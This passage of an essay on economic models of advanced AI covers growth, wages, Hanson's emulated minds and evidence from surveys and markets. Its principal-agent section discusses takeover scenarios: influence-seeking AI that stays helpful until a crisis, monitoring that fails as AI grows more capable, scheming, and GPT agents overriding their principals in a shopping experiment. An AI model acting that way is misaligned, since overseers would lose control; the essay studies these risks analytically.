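| Research only | Anything from a modest change to an explosion, depending on the returns to research | Probably stays above zero |
| Production and research | Explosive in most versions | Falls towards zero |

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) expect larger effects from automated research. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, models several research sectors that use one another's discoveries, and lets higher output fund more research. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. A model that assumes no automation in the other sectors may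 therefore understate the effect of automated research.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to the assumption, made in nearly all of these models, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers it hires, because they have to design, install and test improvements, often one after another. Better tools can raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, an explosion can happen as the standard models imply. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer or never comes, in which case automation only raises the growth rate. Nobody has good estimates of how fast the limit rises.

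The test gives different answers for two claims that people often treat as one. The claim that AI will make the economy grow much faster follows from automating production, whether or not AI improves itself. The claim that automating research would be enough, even if people still produce everything else, depends on how strongly each discovery speeds up the next. People who disagree about this second claim are disagreeing about self-improvement, so a better model of production will not settle it.

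### When leaving something out gives a lower bound

Hanson called his estimates conservative because he left out AI's effect on the pace of technological progress. That reasoning is sound only if stronger self-improvement can only raise the result, which makes the result without it a lower bound. If self-improvement can only lower the result, the model gives an upper bound. If the direction is unknown, or changes as self-improvement gets stronger, the model gives no bound.

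Economists have studied when a model can be simplified without changing the direction of its results. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Comparing Equilibria*, developed a formal way to identify which assumptions are critical to that direction. Milgrom (1994), in *Comparing Optima*, showed that in many models where someone weighs benefits against costs, simplifying how the benefits arise does not affect which way the best choice moves. That is a reason to trust the direction of a result more than its size, but a modeller still has to check, for each result, whether the direction holds when AI improves itself.

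Hanson's claim is likely, but not certain, to hold for growth. If self-improvement made computer prices halve every year instead of every two years, growth in his main case would rise from 45 to 86 percent. But his model leaves out firms' incentives to do research. When AI automates part of the work, those incentives can weaken enough to make growth fall, as in the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones described earlier.

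Leaving out self-improvement probably makes Hanson's estimate of 45 percent growth too low, but the estimate is not a minimum for what would happen in reality. Hanson assumed that capital never wears out and that people can build it instantly, and both assumptions raise growth. The estimate is also sensitive to the weights on the inputs. If all three weights are a fifth larger, with slower general progress so that growth before machine workers stays about the same, output doubles in less than six months. If they are a fifth smaller, with a matching adjustment, growth is only 24 percent.

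For wages, whether leaving out self-improvement gives an upper or a lower bound depends on which version of Hanson's model is right. If self-improvement makes computer prices halve every year, wages in the main case halve every year too, so leaving it out gives an upper bound on wages. If a few jobs stay human, wages eventually grow by 57 percent a year instead of 30, so leaving it out gives a lower bound on wage growth. To tell which bound the model provides, an economist has to know whether customers will pay for human service.

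Other models add reasons why the direction is unclear:

- Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where capital can take the form of robots or of equipment for human workers. Better robots draw investment away from the equipment. If capital's exponent in the human part of the economy is a third, wages rise only if workers' own technology improves more than half as fast as the robots do.
- Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that, for a given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at some particular labour share of income. Automation that lowers the share towards that level raises wages, and automation that takes it further lowers them. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries are still above it, so more automation should raise wages for now. Rapid self-improvement could take a country past the peak.
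- *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates the effect on wages from the effect on labour's share. In its model, AI lowers labour's share once it can replace workers fairly easily, but it lowers wages only if replacement is much easier than existing estimates imply. Those estimates describe past technology, and AI that improves itself may become easier to substitute for people.

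It is even harder to tell whether self-improvement would raise or lower a person's income from capital. Faster growth makes a fixed share of the world's capital more valuable, but self-improvement could also change who owns the capital. The company with the best AI might pull further ahead, or algorithms might become so efficient that many competitors could afford to build their own AI. If output becomes six times as large while a person's share of capital falls to a tenth of what it was, that person's capital income falls by 40 percent. Hanson's assumption that the share stays constant is doubtful even without self-improvement. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live mainly on capital, so the wage earners' share would tend to shrink.

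Safety has no single scale on which to set a bound. Trammell and Korinek point out that an explosion in software alone might not show up in ordinary economic data, while automated production would let AI systems act in the physical world without people. More self-improvement might make AI more dangerous and leave less time to prepare, or it might produce better defences. Bottlenecks also affect benefits and harms differently. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a few tasks AI does badly can hold back growth, but that an AI that is superhuman only at software could still do enormous damage by hacking the financial system. A safety forecast can therefore underestimate the risk if it assumes that bottlenecks limit harm as much as they limit growth.

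The test can still sort arguments about safety. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made a case for AI risk that included a sudden jump in capability. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) describes how the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the jump and still argued that AI with the wrong goals could take the future out of human control. Their argument requires AI to become much more capable than people, but it doesn't require one AI to become much more capable than all the others. The claim that a single system could overpower everyone else does require such a lead, as a LessWrong discussion of the piece points out.

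But a scenario without a sudden jump can still include self-improvement. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, and AI that improves itself could produce either. Anyone who wants to know whether Christiano and Grace's argument needs self-improvement has to repeat the test with AI that becomes more capable only through human research and more compute. The argument would probably still hold, because it depends on how capable AI becomes and not on whether humans or AI improve it, though people would have more time to respond.

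### Mistaking a lower bound for a forecast

If a no-explosion model gives a lower bound of 2 percent growth, actual growth could still be 3 percent or 30 percent. But people often quote the model's result as a confident prediction, even though it rests on a cautious assumption.

Readers could make this mistake with *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the AI company Anthropic that describes three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Innovation contributes very little to this growth. Research receives the same share of GDP as it would without AI, so a larger economy spends more on it, but the extra spending takes decades to have its full effect. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than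 it would have been without AI.

Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound" because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Anyone who quotes that figure as evidence that AI will barely speed up innovation is treating a likely lower bound as a forecast.

Quoting the 15 percent as growth without self-improvement would also be a mistake. The model takes as an input how much AI saves on each task, and Korinek and colleagues explain that the number they choose already includes any gains from recursive self-improvement. The model calculates the effects of those savings, but it doesn't show whether AI could achieve them without improving itself. To use the model for the test, a reader would first have to estimate the savings that human researchers could deliver on their own.

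They also write that the scenarios "are not predictions" and give them no probabilities. Some press coverage was less careful. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) described the model as "projecting" AI's effects and carried the tag "Economic forecast". The News International went further by using the word "predicts" in its headline, *Anthropic's new model predicts how AI could reshape the US economy* (2026).

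Some estimates aren't lower bounds, because they leave out some factors that would raise them and others that would reduce them. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Anthropic calculated that its existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade, though it wrote that this "isn't a prediction of the future". Holding AI at its current level makes the figure too low, while ignoring how slowly businesses adopt new tools and how often the AI fails makes it too high. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company later halved the estimate after taking failures into account.

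## Using the models as a source of ideas

A model can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe its forecast. The forecast depends on every assumption in the model, but a mechanism inside it (a chain of causes linking one change to another) may depend on only a few. For example, Hanson's 1998 prediction that wages would halve every two years depends on his figure for computer prices, but the mechanism behind it, that nobody pays a person more than a machine costs for the same work, doesn't depend on that figure.

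To get from a model to an idea worth investigating:

1. State the mechanism as a chain of causes, without the model's numbers.
2. List the assumptions that the chain uses, and leave out those that only the forecast needs.
3. Check each assumption against advanced AI, which may differ from the workers or machines in the model.
4. Record what would make the mechanism fail.

The result is a hypothesis. The model shows that the mechanism is coherent, but evidence that it operates in reality has to come from elsewhere.

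### Hanson's economy of copied minds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by emulated people, or ems. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to share that person's habits and skills. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make, then applies standard results from economics and other sciences to predict many features of their world, from wages to the layout of cities. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg predicted that the book would become a classic, partly because it contains so much to disagree with.

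Hanson expects copying to push almost all wages down to within about four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. Suppose programmers earn 50 dollars an hour and the hardware to run an em costs 1 dollar an hour. Anyone who makes another copy of a good programmer gains 49 dollars an hour, so people keep making copies. The copies compete for work and push the wage down until it is close to 1 dollar and copying is no longer profitable. This requires roughly 1,000 different people whose ems compete for jobs, presumably because one programmer without rivals could keep wages up by limiting the number of copies.

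As in Hanson's 1998 model, the economy can build its own workers, so their number can grow very quickly. Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, partly because today's factories can make machines equivalent to their own in one to three months, and partly because growth has sped up sharply before. In a talk about the book, he put the economy's doubling time at about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. The move to farming made growth 250 times as fast, and the move to industry made it another 67 times as fast. Another transition of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two transitions are a weak basis for predicting a third. The factory argument is a better source of ideas because engineers can check it.

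Two assumptions keep ems from setting off an intelligence explosion. The first is that brains are so complex that nobody can usefully redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. The second is that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, perhaps within a century. Hanson based the second assumption on informal conversations in which AI experts told him that their own fields had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level in 20 years. At 5 percent every 20 years, the whole distance would take 400 years.

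Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, objected that better AI would probably come before ems. He pointed out that Hanson had set aside large surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years, but accepted a few enthusiastic futurists' word on brain emulation. Alexander also argued that engineers usually build a technology before anyone understands the biological version, as when the Wright brothers built a plane that didn't flap its wings. AI software has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so Alexander seems to have been right about the order.

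Even if ems came first, better AI might soon replace them. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two. After that, he told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, "something else may happen, I know not what". Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Alexander's review, called the scenario "very incomplete" for this reason. He expected superintelligent AI to follow, and thought people's fate would then depend on who built it and how much effort they put into safety.

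Ems might also end their own era sooner by speeding up AI research. They typically run 1,000 times as fast as people, so if thinking time were the only constraint, they could do 400 years of research in five months. Hanson expects the em economy to double many times before AI software reaches human level. The era could still be short, since ten doublings at three weeks each take only seven months.

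In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em* (2016), Hanson claimed expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change, but less on how likely that was. He later became more confident about the likelihood and gave the book an 80 percent chance of being a useful guide. He argued that software improves through many small innovations, so ems would still find plenty of work whenever they arrived.

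A reader looking for ideas can ignore how likely the scenario is, but only if Hanson reasons soundly from ems to their consequences. The economist Bryan Caplan thought he didn't, and wrote on Econlib (2016) that he could have suspended his disbelief about the technology if Hanson had reasoned rigorously from it. For such a reader, this objection is more serious than Alexander's, and the way to deal with it is to check each mechanism separately.

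### Applying the wage mechanism to AI software

When workers can be copied cheaply, their number grows until competition lowers their pay to what they cost to run. The table lists the assumptions behind this wage mechanism.

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI software? | What would make the mechanism fail |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a trained worker costs little | Yes, because copying a model means copying files | Every copy needs long training on the job |
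| The supply of hardware can grow | Partly | Shortages of chips or electricity keep running costs high |
| Rival workers compete | Uncertain, because few companies make the best models | One company stays ahead and charges far more than its costs |
| Nobody restricts copying | Mostly | Governments agree on limits and can enforce them |
| Copies do the job as well as people | It depends on the job | Customers pay extra for a human |

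The mechanism does not depend on brain scanning, humanlike minds or slow progress in other AI, so a reader can reject all three and still take it seriously. Rapid improvement in AI would make people's wages fall faster, as in the main case of Hanson's 1998 model. But it could also weaken competition, because a company whose model is always well ahead of its rivals' models can charge much more than the model costs to run.

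Hanson's conclusion that labour's share of world income will rise does not carry over to AI software owned by companies. He expects the rise, even though each em is poor, because ems do nearly all the work and are paid wages for it. If companies own the software that does the work, the same money counts as income from capital.

Another idea in the book already fits AI quite well. Hanson predicts that "spurs" will do most em work. A spur is a copy of an em, made at the start of the working day and ended or retired by its close. Training one em and then copying it spreads the cost of training over all the copies. Companies now use AI models similarly, training a model once and starting a fresh session for each task. If training costs $1 billion and the model does 10 billion tasks, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each.

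Spurs could also allow a new kind of bargaining. Suppose a seller has a secret that would persuade a buyer, but can't show it to the buyer without giving it away. Each puts a copy of themselves in a sealed computer. The seller's copy tells the buyer's copy everything, and only a yes or a no leaves the computer. Governments might use AI in the same way to check one another's claims without exposing secrets. But the buyer can trust a copy of himself because it has his memories and values, whereas an AI's goals might differ from its user's.

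### Principals, agents and AI takeover

Economists study that problem in principal-agent theory. A principal is someone who needs another party, the agent, to act for them, but the agent has different interests and the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. An agency rent is whatever the agent earns beyond the minimum needed to hire it.

Suppose a job succeeds 90 percent of the time if the agent works hard and 60 percent of the time if it doesn't. The agent needs 300 dollars to compensate for hard work, and the principal can see only whether the job succeeded. Hard work raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for the agent only if the bonus for success is at least 1,000 dollars. With that bonus, the agent earns 900 dollars on average, which includes a rent of 600 dollars beyond compensation for the effort. If the job succeeded 80 percent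 of the time without hard work, success would be weaker evidence of effort. The bonus would then have to be 3,000 dollars, and the rent would be 2,400. A principal who could watch the agent work would pay only 300 dollars.

Hanson used this theory to argue against Christiano's case that AI is risky even without a sudden jump in capability. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, expects AI to become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, AI that runs law enforcement might reduce complaints by suppressing them. Human judgement would gradually lose its influence over society. He also thinks training could produce AI systems that seek influence, since performing well in training is a good way to gain it. These systems would stay helpful until some crisis, when so many could fail together that people could not recover. Christiano thinks fast progress would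 make all this worse, but he is worried even if the change takes several years.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson replied that he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supported such an outcome. Economists had found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination among agents, but greater intelligence was not among them. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, yet still typically imply only modest rents. He thought it plausible that if AI doubles the value of what we do, the losses from imperfect agents will also roughly double, which leaves us better off. As an example, he said a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would probably not be worse off if all the candidates became more capable. Hanson concluded that the burden of argument lay with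 anyone who thought AI would be radically different.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He said ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich. People would also get richer unless there was a conflict, but their share of influence over the future would shrink. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer but could leave them worse off if the two countries fought. Principal-agent theory covers how much an agent can extract while doing its job, not what it does with the proceeds. If an agent buys a gun with her pay and later shoots the principal, the harm doesn't count as agency rent.

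Carlier and Davidson also found that economists had rarely studied agents more capable than their principals. The agents in most models reason perfectly, as Hanson wrote, but so do the principals. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively, by their account, and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. So the modest rents in the literature are mainly evidence about principals and agents who reason equally well. A comment on the review noted that it doesn't explain how they searched, so it's hard to know whether they missed anything.

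Hanson's young monarch is less capable than the agent, but can rely on courts and rival advisers who are as capable as the agent. Stuart Armstrong objected that Hanson's argument depends on institutions like these, because most principal-agent models assume that somebody can enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson think this assumption is reasonable if AI is about as smart as people or if powerful AIs do the enforcing, but not if AI improves so fast that institutions can no longer punish it. They add that people would stop using AI if they couldn't enforce contracts with it. A reader replied that people might discover the problem too late, or might keep using AI because the benefits still seemed larger than the losses.

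Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which excludes the accidents Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about, in which an AI achieves its goal in a way nobody foresaw. Carlier and Davidson quote an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask an AI to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It finds a chemical reaction that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, explained that a model of this would be easy to write, but its conclusion would follow so directly from its assumptions that few economists would bother to write it.

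Hanson answered in the comments that people in real agency relationships are often unaware of things too, so if this caused large failures that existing models couldn't explain, economists would have had good reason to include unawareness in their models. That is a fair point about human agents, but economists have never had to explain the behaviour of agents far more capable than everyone else. The literature is therefore weak evidence on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. It is more useful as a list of things that affect rents, and Carlier and Davidson think new models of AI agents could help estimate those rents. They warn against expecting a single answer, because small changes in a model's assumptions can completely change its results.

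### Extending the theory to AI

Before Hanson and Christiano's exchange, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) had applied the theory to AI more directly, comparing an AI's instructions to a contract that doesn't cover every situation. A contract for a delivery of peas might not specify what happens if the peas are rotten, and an AI's designers will also leave gaps in its instructions. The paper starts from the principal's lack of foresight, which most agency models leave out.

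In *Of Models and Tin-Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which their principal's interests conflicted with other aims. Both sometimes overrode the principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adapted more to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. The experiment shows that the conflict can arise with real AI systems. But both models were much weaker than today's, and the results don't show how rents change when the agent is far more capable than the principal.

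*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends principal-agent theory to AI agents that delegate work to other AI agents. It applies the theory to scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and argues that economists had already defined several behaviours that AI researchers recently gave new names. An online tutorial, *AI Alignment as a Principal-Agent Problem*, makes the agent's capability a variable. In its model, monitoring becomes more expensive and less effective as capability grows, and incentives work less well once the agent has better alternatives to cooperating. The tutorial illustrates how someone could add the mismatch that Carlier and Davidson found missing, though it doesn't establish how real AI will behave.

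### Which ideas need AI to change slowly

Some of these ideas work at any speed of progress, because they depend only on costs or on what people can observe. Others work only if people and institutions have enough time to adapt.

| Idea | Does it need AI capability to change slowly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying pushes pay towards running costs | No | Copying is quick, though a company with a large lead may face little competition |
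| Training once and copying for each task saves money | No | Frequent new models reduce the saving but don't remove it |
| Ems develop their own careers, customs and politics | Yes | Better AI could replace ems before these have time to form |
| Agents profit from what principals can't see | No | A bigger gap in ability probably makes monitoring harder |
| Rents stay modest as agents get smarter | Yes | Principals have to get better at monitoring too |
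| Contracts keep agents in line | Yes | Whoever enforces them has to remain strong enough |
| People stop using AI that they can't control | Yes | They have to discover the problem in time |

The last three ideas depend on slow change, but slow change isn't enough to make them work. Even if AI took decades to become far more capable than its principals, they would still lose control if they hadn't used that time to improve monitoring and enforcement.

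Copying, which drives wages down in Hanson's book, could either help or harm principals. Carlier and Davidson suggest it would increase competition between AI agents and so limit their rents. In the earlier example, agents who could pay for the job would bid up to 600 dollars for it, and the rent would disappear. But copies of the same model might coordinate easily, which Hanson lists among the things that make agents harder to manage. Researchers could test this by having copies of one model bid for the same job and seeing whether they undercut one another. They would have to repeat the test with each new model, because more capable copies might be better at coordinating.

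## Checking the models against what has happened

Evidence about advanced AI is hard to get before it exists, but economists can compare their models with the past and with the early effects of today's AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how much such comparisons can show in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They mainly disagreed about whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks or hours, but they kept returning to which theories to trust on such a subject.

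### The 2008 dispute over method

Hanson set out his rule in a post called "Test Near, Apply Far". He argued that theories are easy to invent, so we should rely on those that have already worked in areas we know a lot about, and that the distant future is the wrong place to try new methods. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast that far ahead. He said yes, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on questions that resolve soon and that other methods can also answer.

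In the comments, Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas that someone could have tested before humans existed. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence an observer would have had, and that some observers "may well not have had enough to do a decent job". This was a concession, since it means his rule may sometimes leave us with no reliable theory of something new. An untested theory wouldn't necessarily do better, though.

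Yudkowsky answered at more length the next day in "Underconstrained Abstractions". He objected that several theories can fit the same past and still disagree about the future. His example was Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The table gives three explanations he considered and what each implies if chip researchers suddenly think 100 times as fast.

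| What drives the doubling | What happens when researchers speed up |
|---|---|
| The passage of time | Chips still take two years to double |
| A fixed amount of thinking per doubling | Chips double every week |
| Growing investment, with each doubling harder than the last | Chips improve much faster at first, then slow down again |

Decades of data on chips fit all three explanations, because no chip researcher had ever thought faster than a human.

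Yudkowsky found the same problem in growth theory. One well-known model assumes that people create new ideas by combining old ones. A hundred ideas can form 161,700 groups of three, and two hundred can form 1.3 million, so researchers will never run out of combinations to try. The model may fit the data, but the data only test its claim that there are more ideas than people to develop them. Any other formula that implies this would fit equally well.

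Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was asking people to believe new theories that nobody had vetted, whereas hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing growth models with one another and with data. Yudkowsky then asked what would have happened to Moore's law if computers had been able to do a researcher's work since 1970, and which vetted theory Hanson would use to answer. Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it ignored minds faster than human ones and treated Moore's law as exogenous, so machine workers became cheaper without speeding up progress in chips. He also asked how many assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it counted as unvetted too.

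Hanson replied that the paper's endogenous version, based on learning from practice, was the simplest standard model of that kind. He also said that economists' simplest models combine the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky replied that these factors are not interchangeable in research, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. He argued that someone whose computers become 100 times as fast can run 100 times as many researchers or the same researchers 100 times as fast. They will choose whichever is better, so the effect must be at least as large as giving the original researchers 100 times as long. Hanson agreed that it would be reasonable to treat researchers' speed differently from their number.

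Yudkowsky's criticism of the main version of Hanson's model was right. The version with learning from practice only partly addresses that criticism. Its machine workers improve technology, but only by producing goods, so how fast a researcher thinks makes no difference. Hanson's complaint also stands, because Yudkowsky had no tested theory of his own.

Hanson added a different argument in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". In his example, a company studies many possible models of demand for its product. In some it loses a million dollars, and in the others it makes billions. The company concludes that it is a good investment even if the chance of making billions is only 0.1 percent. Hanson wrote that investors should doubt this, because very few million-dollar investments ever make billions, however many models allow it. He also pointed out that feedback loops are common in ordinary growth. For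 example, cheaper transport allows more specialisation, including in making better transport.

Yudkowsky answered that some companies do grow explosively, so no universal law of diminishing returns prevents it. He thought AI differed from Hanson's examples because an AI's work would improve the AI itself. He compared this to reinvesting the payments from a bond instead of just collecting them. At 10 percent interest, 1,000 dollars becomes 4,000 after 30 years if the owner sets the payments aside, and about 17,400 if the owner reinvests them. Hanson was not persuaded that this feedback set AI apart, because better transport also speeds up the improvement of transport.

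Hanson's rule is good for eliminating models that can't explain familiar things. But it has the same weakness as Friedman's test, because the predictions of models with and without AI self-improvement can match for years, as a calculation in the next section shows. Anyone who cites a model's good record should therefore ask which of its assumptions that record has tested.

### Whose predictions did better

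*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate, scores the predictions on which strong evidence was available by then. It judges them by whose view would have left a believer less surprised by events.

Yudkowsky did better on two points. He expected AI to arrive before emulated brains, and he dismissed Cyc, a project to build AI by entering facts about the world by hand, which Hanson considered promising. Hanson did better on three. He expected AI systems to converge on similar designs, which would make it easy for them to share what they had learned, and he expected an improvement made by one project to help others. He also put more weight on computing power, whereas Yudkowsky thought a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind as smart as a human's. The review concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall, though a reader who cared most about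 Cyc could call it a draw.

Some commenters scored the same items differently. One thought Yudkowsky had been right about sharing, because two language models can't exchange what they know except by training on each other's output. Another agreed, because developers mostly retrain AI systems from scratch. The second commenter also thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better on how soon AI would arrive and how general it would be, and Hanson on the importance of computing power and large investments.

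The result on computing power also looks less one-sided now. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times every year. But they note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on more computing power, so Hanson's point still holds in a weaker form.

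The review treats the result as support for Hanson's method, because his successful predictions about shared designs came from economics, while Yudkowsky's mistaken ones about computing power came from his interpretation of human evolution. This is reasonable, but the sample is tiny. None of the scored predictions addressed whether AI progress speeds up once AI starts improving itself, so even a win for Hanson wouldn't justify leaving self-improvement out of a model.

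### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

A forecast of AI's effect on output combines assumptions about how capable AI becomes, how much people use it, and how much that use raises production. Self-improvement directly affects only capability. If a forecast fails because businesses adopt AI slowly, the failure is not evidence about whether AI can improve itself.

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent in ten years, is the product of two numbers. He assumed that businesses would by then find it profitable to use AI for tasks that make up about 4.6 percent of the economy, and that they would save about 14 percent on each. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* justifies the multiplication with a version of Hulten's theorem, according to which a small saving in one part of the economy raises total output in proportion to that part's size. The corresponding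 rise in GDP is 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

Acemoglu took the estimates for both numbers from early studies, so the calculation assumes that AI's abilities stay roughly at the level of those studies. It also leaves out AI's effect on research. If AI could save 30 percent on 20 percent of tasks, the same formula would give 6 percent, about nine times as much. Human researchers with more computing power could make that much progress without AI's help. So if productivity rises much faster than Acemoglu estimated, the first assumption to question is that AI's abilities stay the same, and self-improvement is only one possible reason they might have grown.

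Official productivity statistics are too noisy to test an effect as small as Acemoglu's, which averages 0.07 percentage points a year. US productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1947, according to MIT, and that growth usually varies from one year to the next by much more than 0.07 points. The statistics could more easily confirm or rule out a larger forecast, such as the 2023 estimate by the economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years.

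Company accounts offer another test. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that, among large US companies from 2016 to 2025, those using AI more heavily did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The gains may not have arrived yet. The comparison may also be misleading, because outside the technology sector, companies with less productive employees might find AI most attractive.

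### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from surveys of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys in the first three countries, and the American and British surveys confirm each respondent's identity and pay nobody. These safeguards matter because up to 80 percent of respondents in paid online surveys of executives can be impostors.

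Of these firms, 69 percent used AI, but 89 percent of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. The average gain in productivity, measured as sales per employee, was 0.29 percent. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, 2.3 percent.

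So far, this is close to what Acemoglu predicted. If the GDP gain he estimated for the decade came evenly, it would be 0.3 to 0.5 percent after three years. But executives expect as much from the next three years as he expected from ten. If they are right, his estimate is too low, most likely because AI's abilities and its use have both grown beyond what the early studies covered.

The executives' forecasts are worth taking seriously because Yotzov and colleagues found that the same panels had predicted their own sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately. But sales and employment are familiar quantities, and the accuracy may not carry over to three-year forecasts about a new technology. The British executives have already raised the productivity gain they expect, from 1.5 percent in early 2025 to 1.9 percent the following winter.

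The survey also can't measure expectations of explosive growth. The highest of its five answer categories was an increase of more than 5 percent, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every answer in that category as 7.5 percent. About 12 percent of executives chose it for the next three years. If those executives expected gains of 30 percent, the average would be about 4 percent instead of 1.4. Even if every executive expected output per worker to double, the survey's average would be 7.5 percent.

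Other evidence also suggests small effects so far. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a second survey of executives, found little sign that AI would soon reduce total employment. Larger companies expected to cut jobs and smaller ones to add a few, while work shifted from routine clerical roles to technical ones. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, finds that effects in labour force surveys and official records are modest compared with those in experiments. It suggests that firms need time to reorganise work, train people and make other investments before they see the full benefit.

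If productivity rises by less than executives expect, the cause is probably slow reorganisation. If it rises by more, either firms adopted AI faster than expected or AI became more capable than expected. An economist couldn't tell from either result whether AI had been improving itself, because executives see what AI does in their firms, not how its developers made it.

### Nordhaus's signs of a singularity

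In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus built a model in which growth accelerates without limit if computers can replace other inputs to production easily enough. He then listed signs that should appear in economic data as an economy approaches such a singularity.

The signs to look for follow from the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to everything else. If the elasticity is 1.5, firms buy so much more computing that their spending on it rises by 41 percent relative to their other spending. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy somewhat more computing, but their relative spending on it falls by 29 percent. So if the elasticity is above 1 and computing keeps getting cheaper, computing's share of spending should keep growing, capital owners' share of income should rise, and productivity growth should eventually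 accelerate.

Nordhaus found most of the signs of a singularity missing. A few were present, including a rise in capital's share of income, but those trends were so slow that they would take many decades to produce one.

His data came from before the current AI boom. The productivity sign is still missing, since no large effects on GDP had appeared by October 2026. Spending on AI is growing fast but from a small base. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $100 billion a year, roughly 0.1 percent of world output. If that share tripled every year, it would pass 10 percent in a little over four years. We can't count on such growth lasting, but the example shows how little we can learn about a new industry from a slow trend in old data.

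The missing signs are evidence against a boom in which computers replace other inputs throughout the economy, but they don't show whether AI is speeding up AI research. Computers in Nordhaus's model improve at a rate he assumed, so his singularity, like Hanson's boom, doesn't need self-improving AI. And an AI that improved itself inside a few companies might not change capital's share of national income until much later.

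### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets provide a test that doesn't require waiting for AI to affect output, because investors act on what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save at all. Either belief should make borrowers offer higher interest rates to attract savings. In a standard formula,

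$$r = \rho + \gamma g + m$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and $m$ is the yearly probability of extinction. If impatience is 1 percent and $\gamma$ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent.

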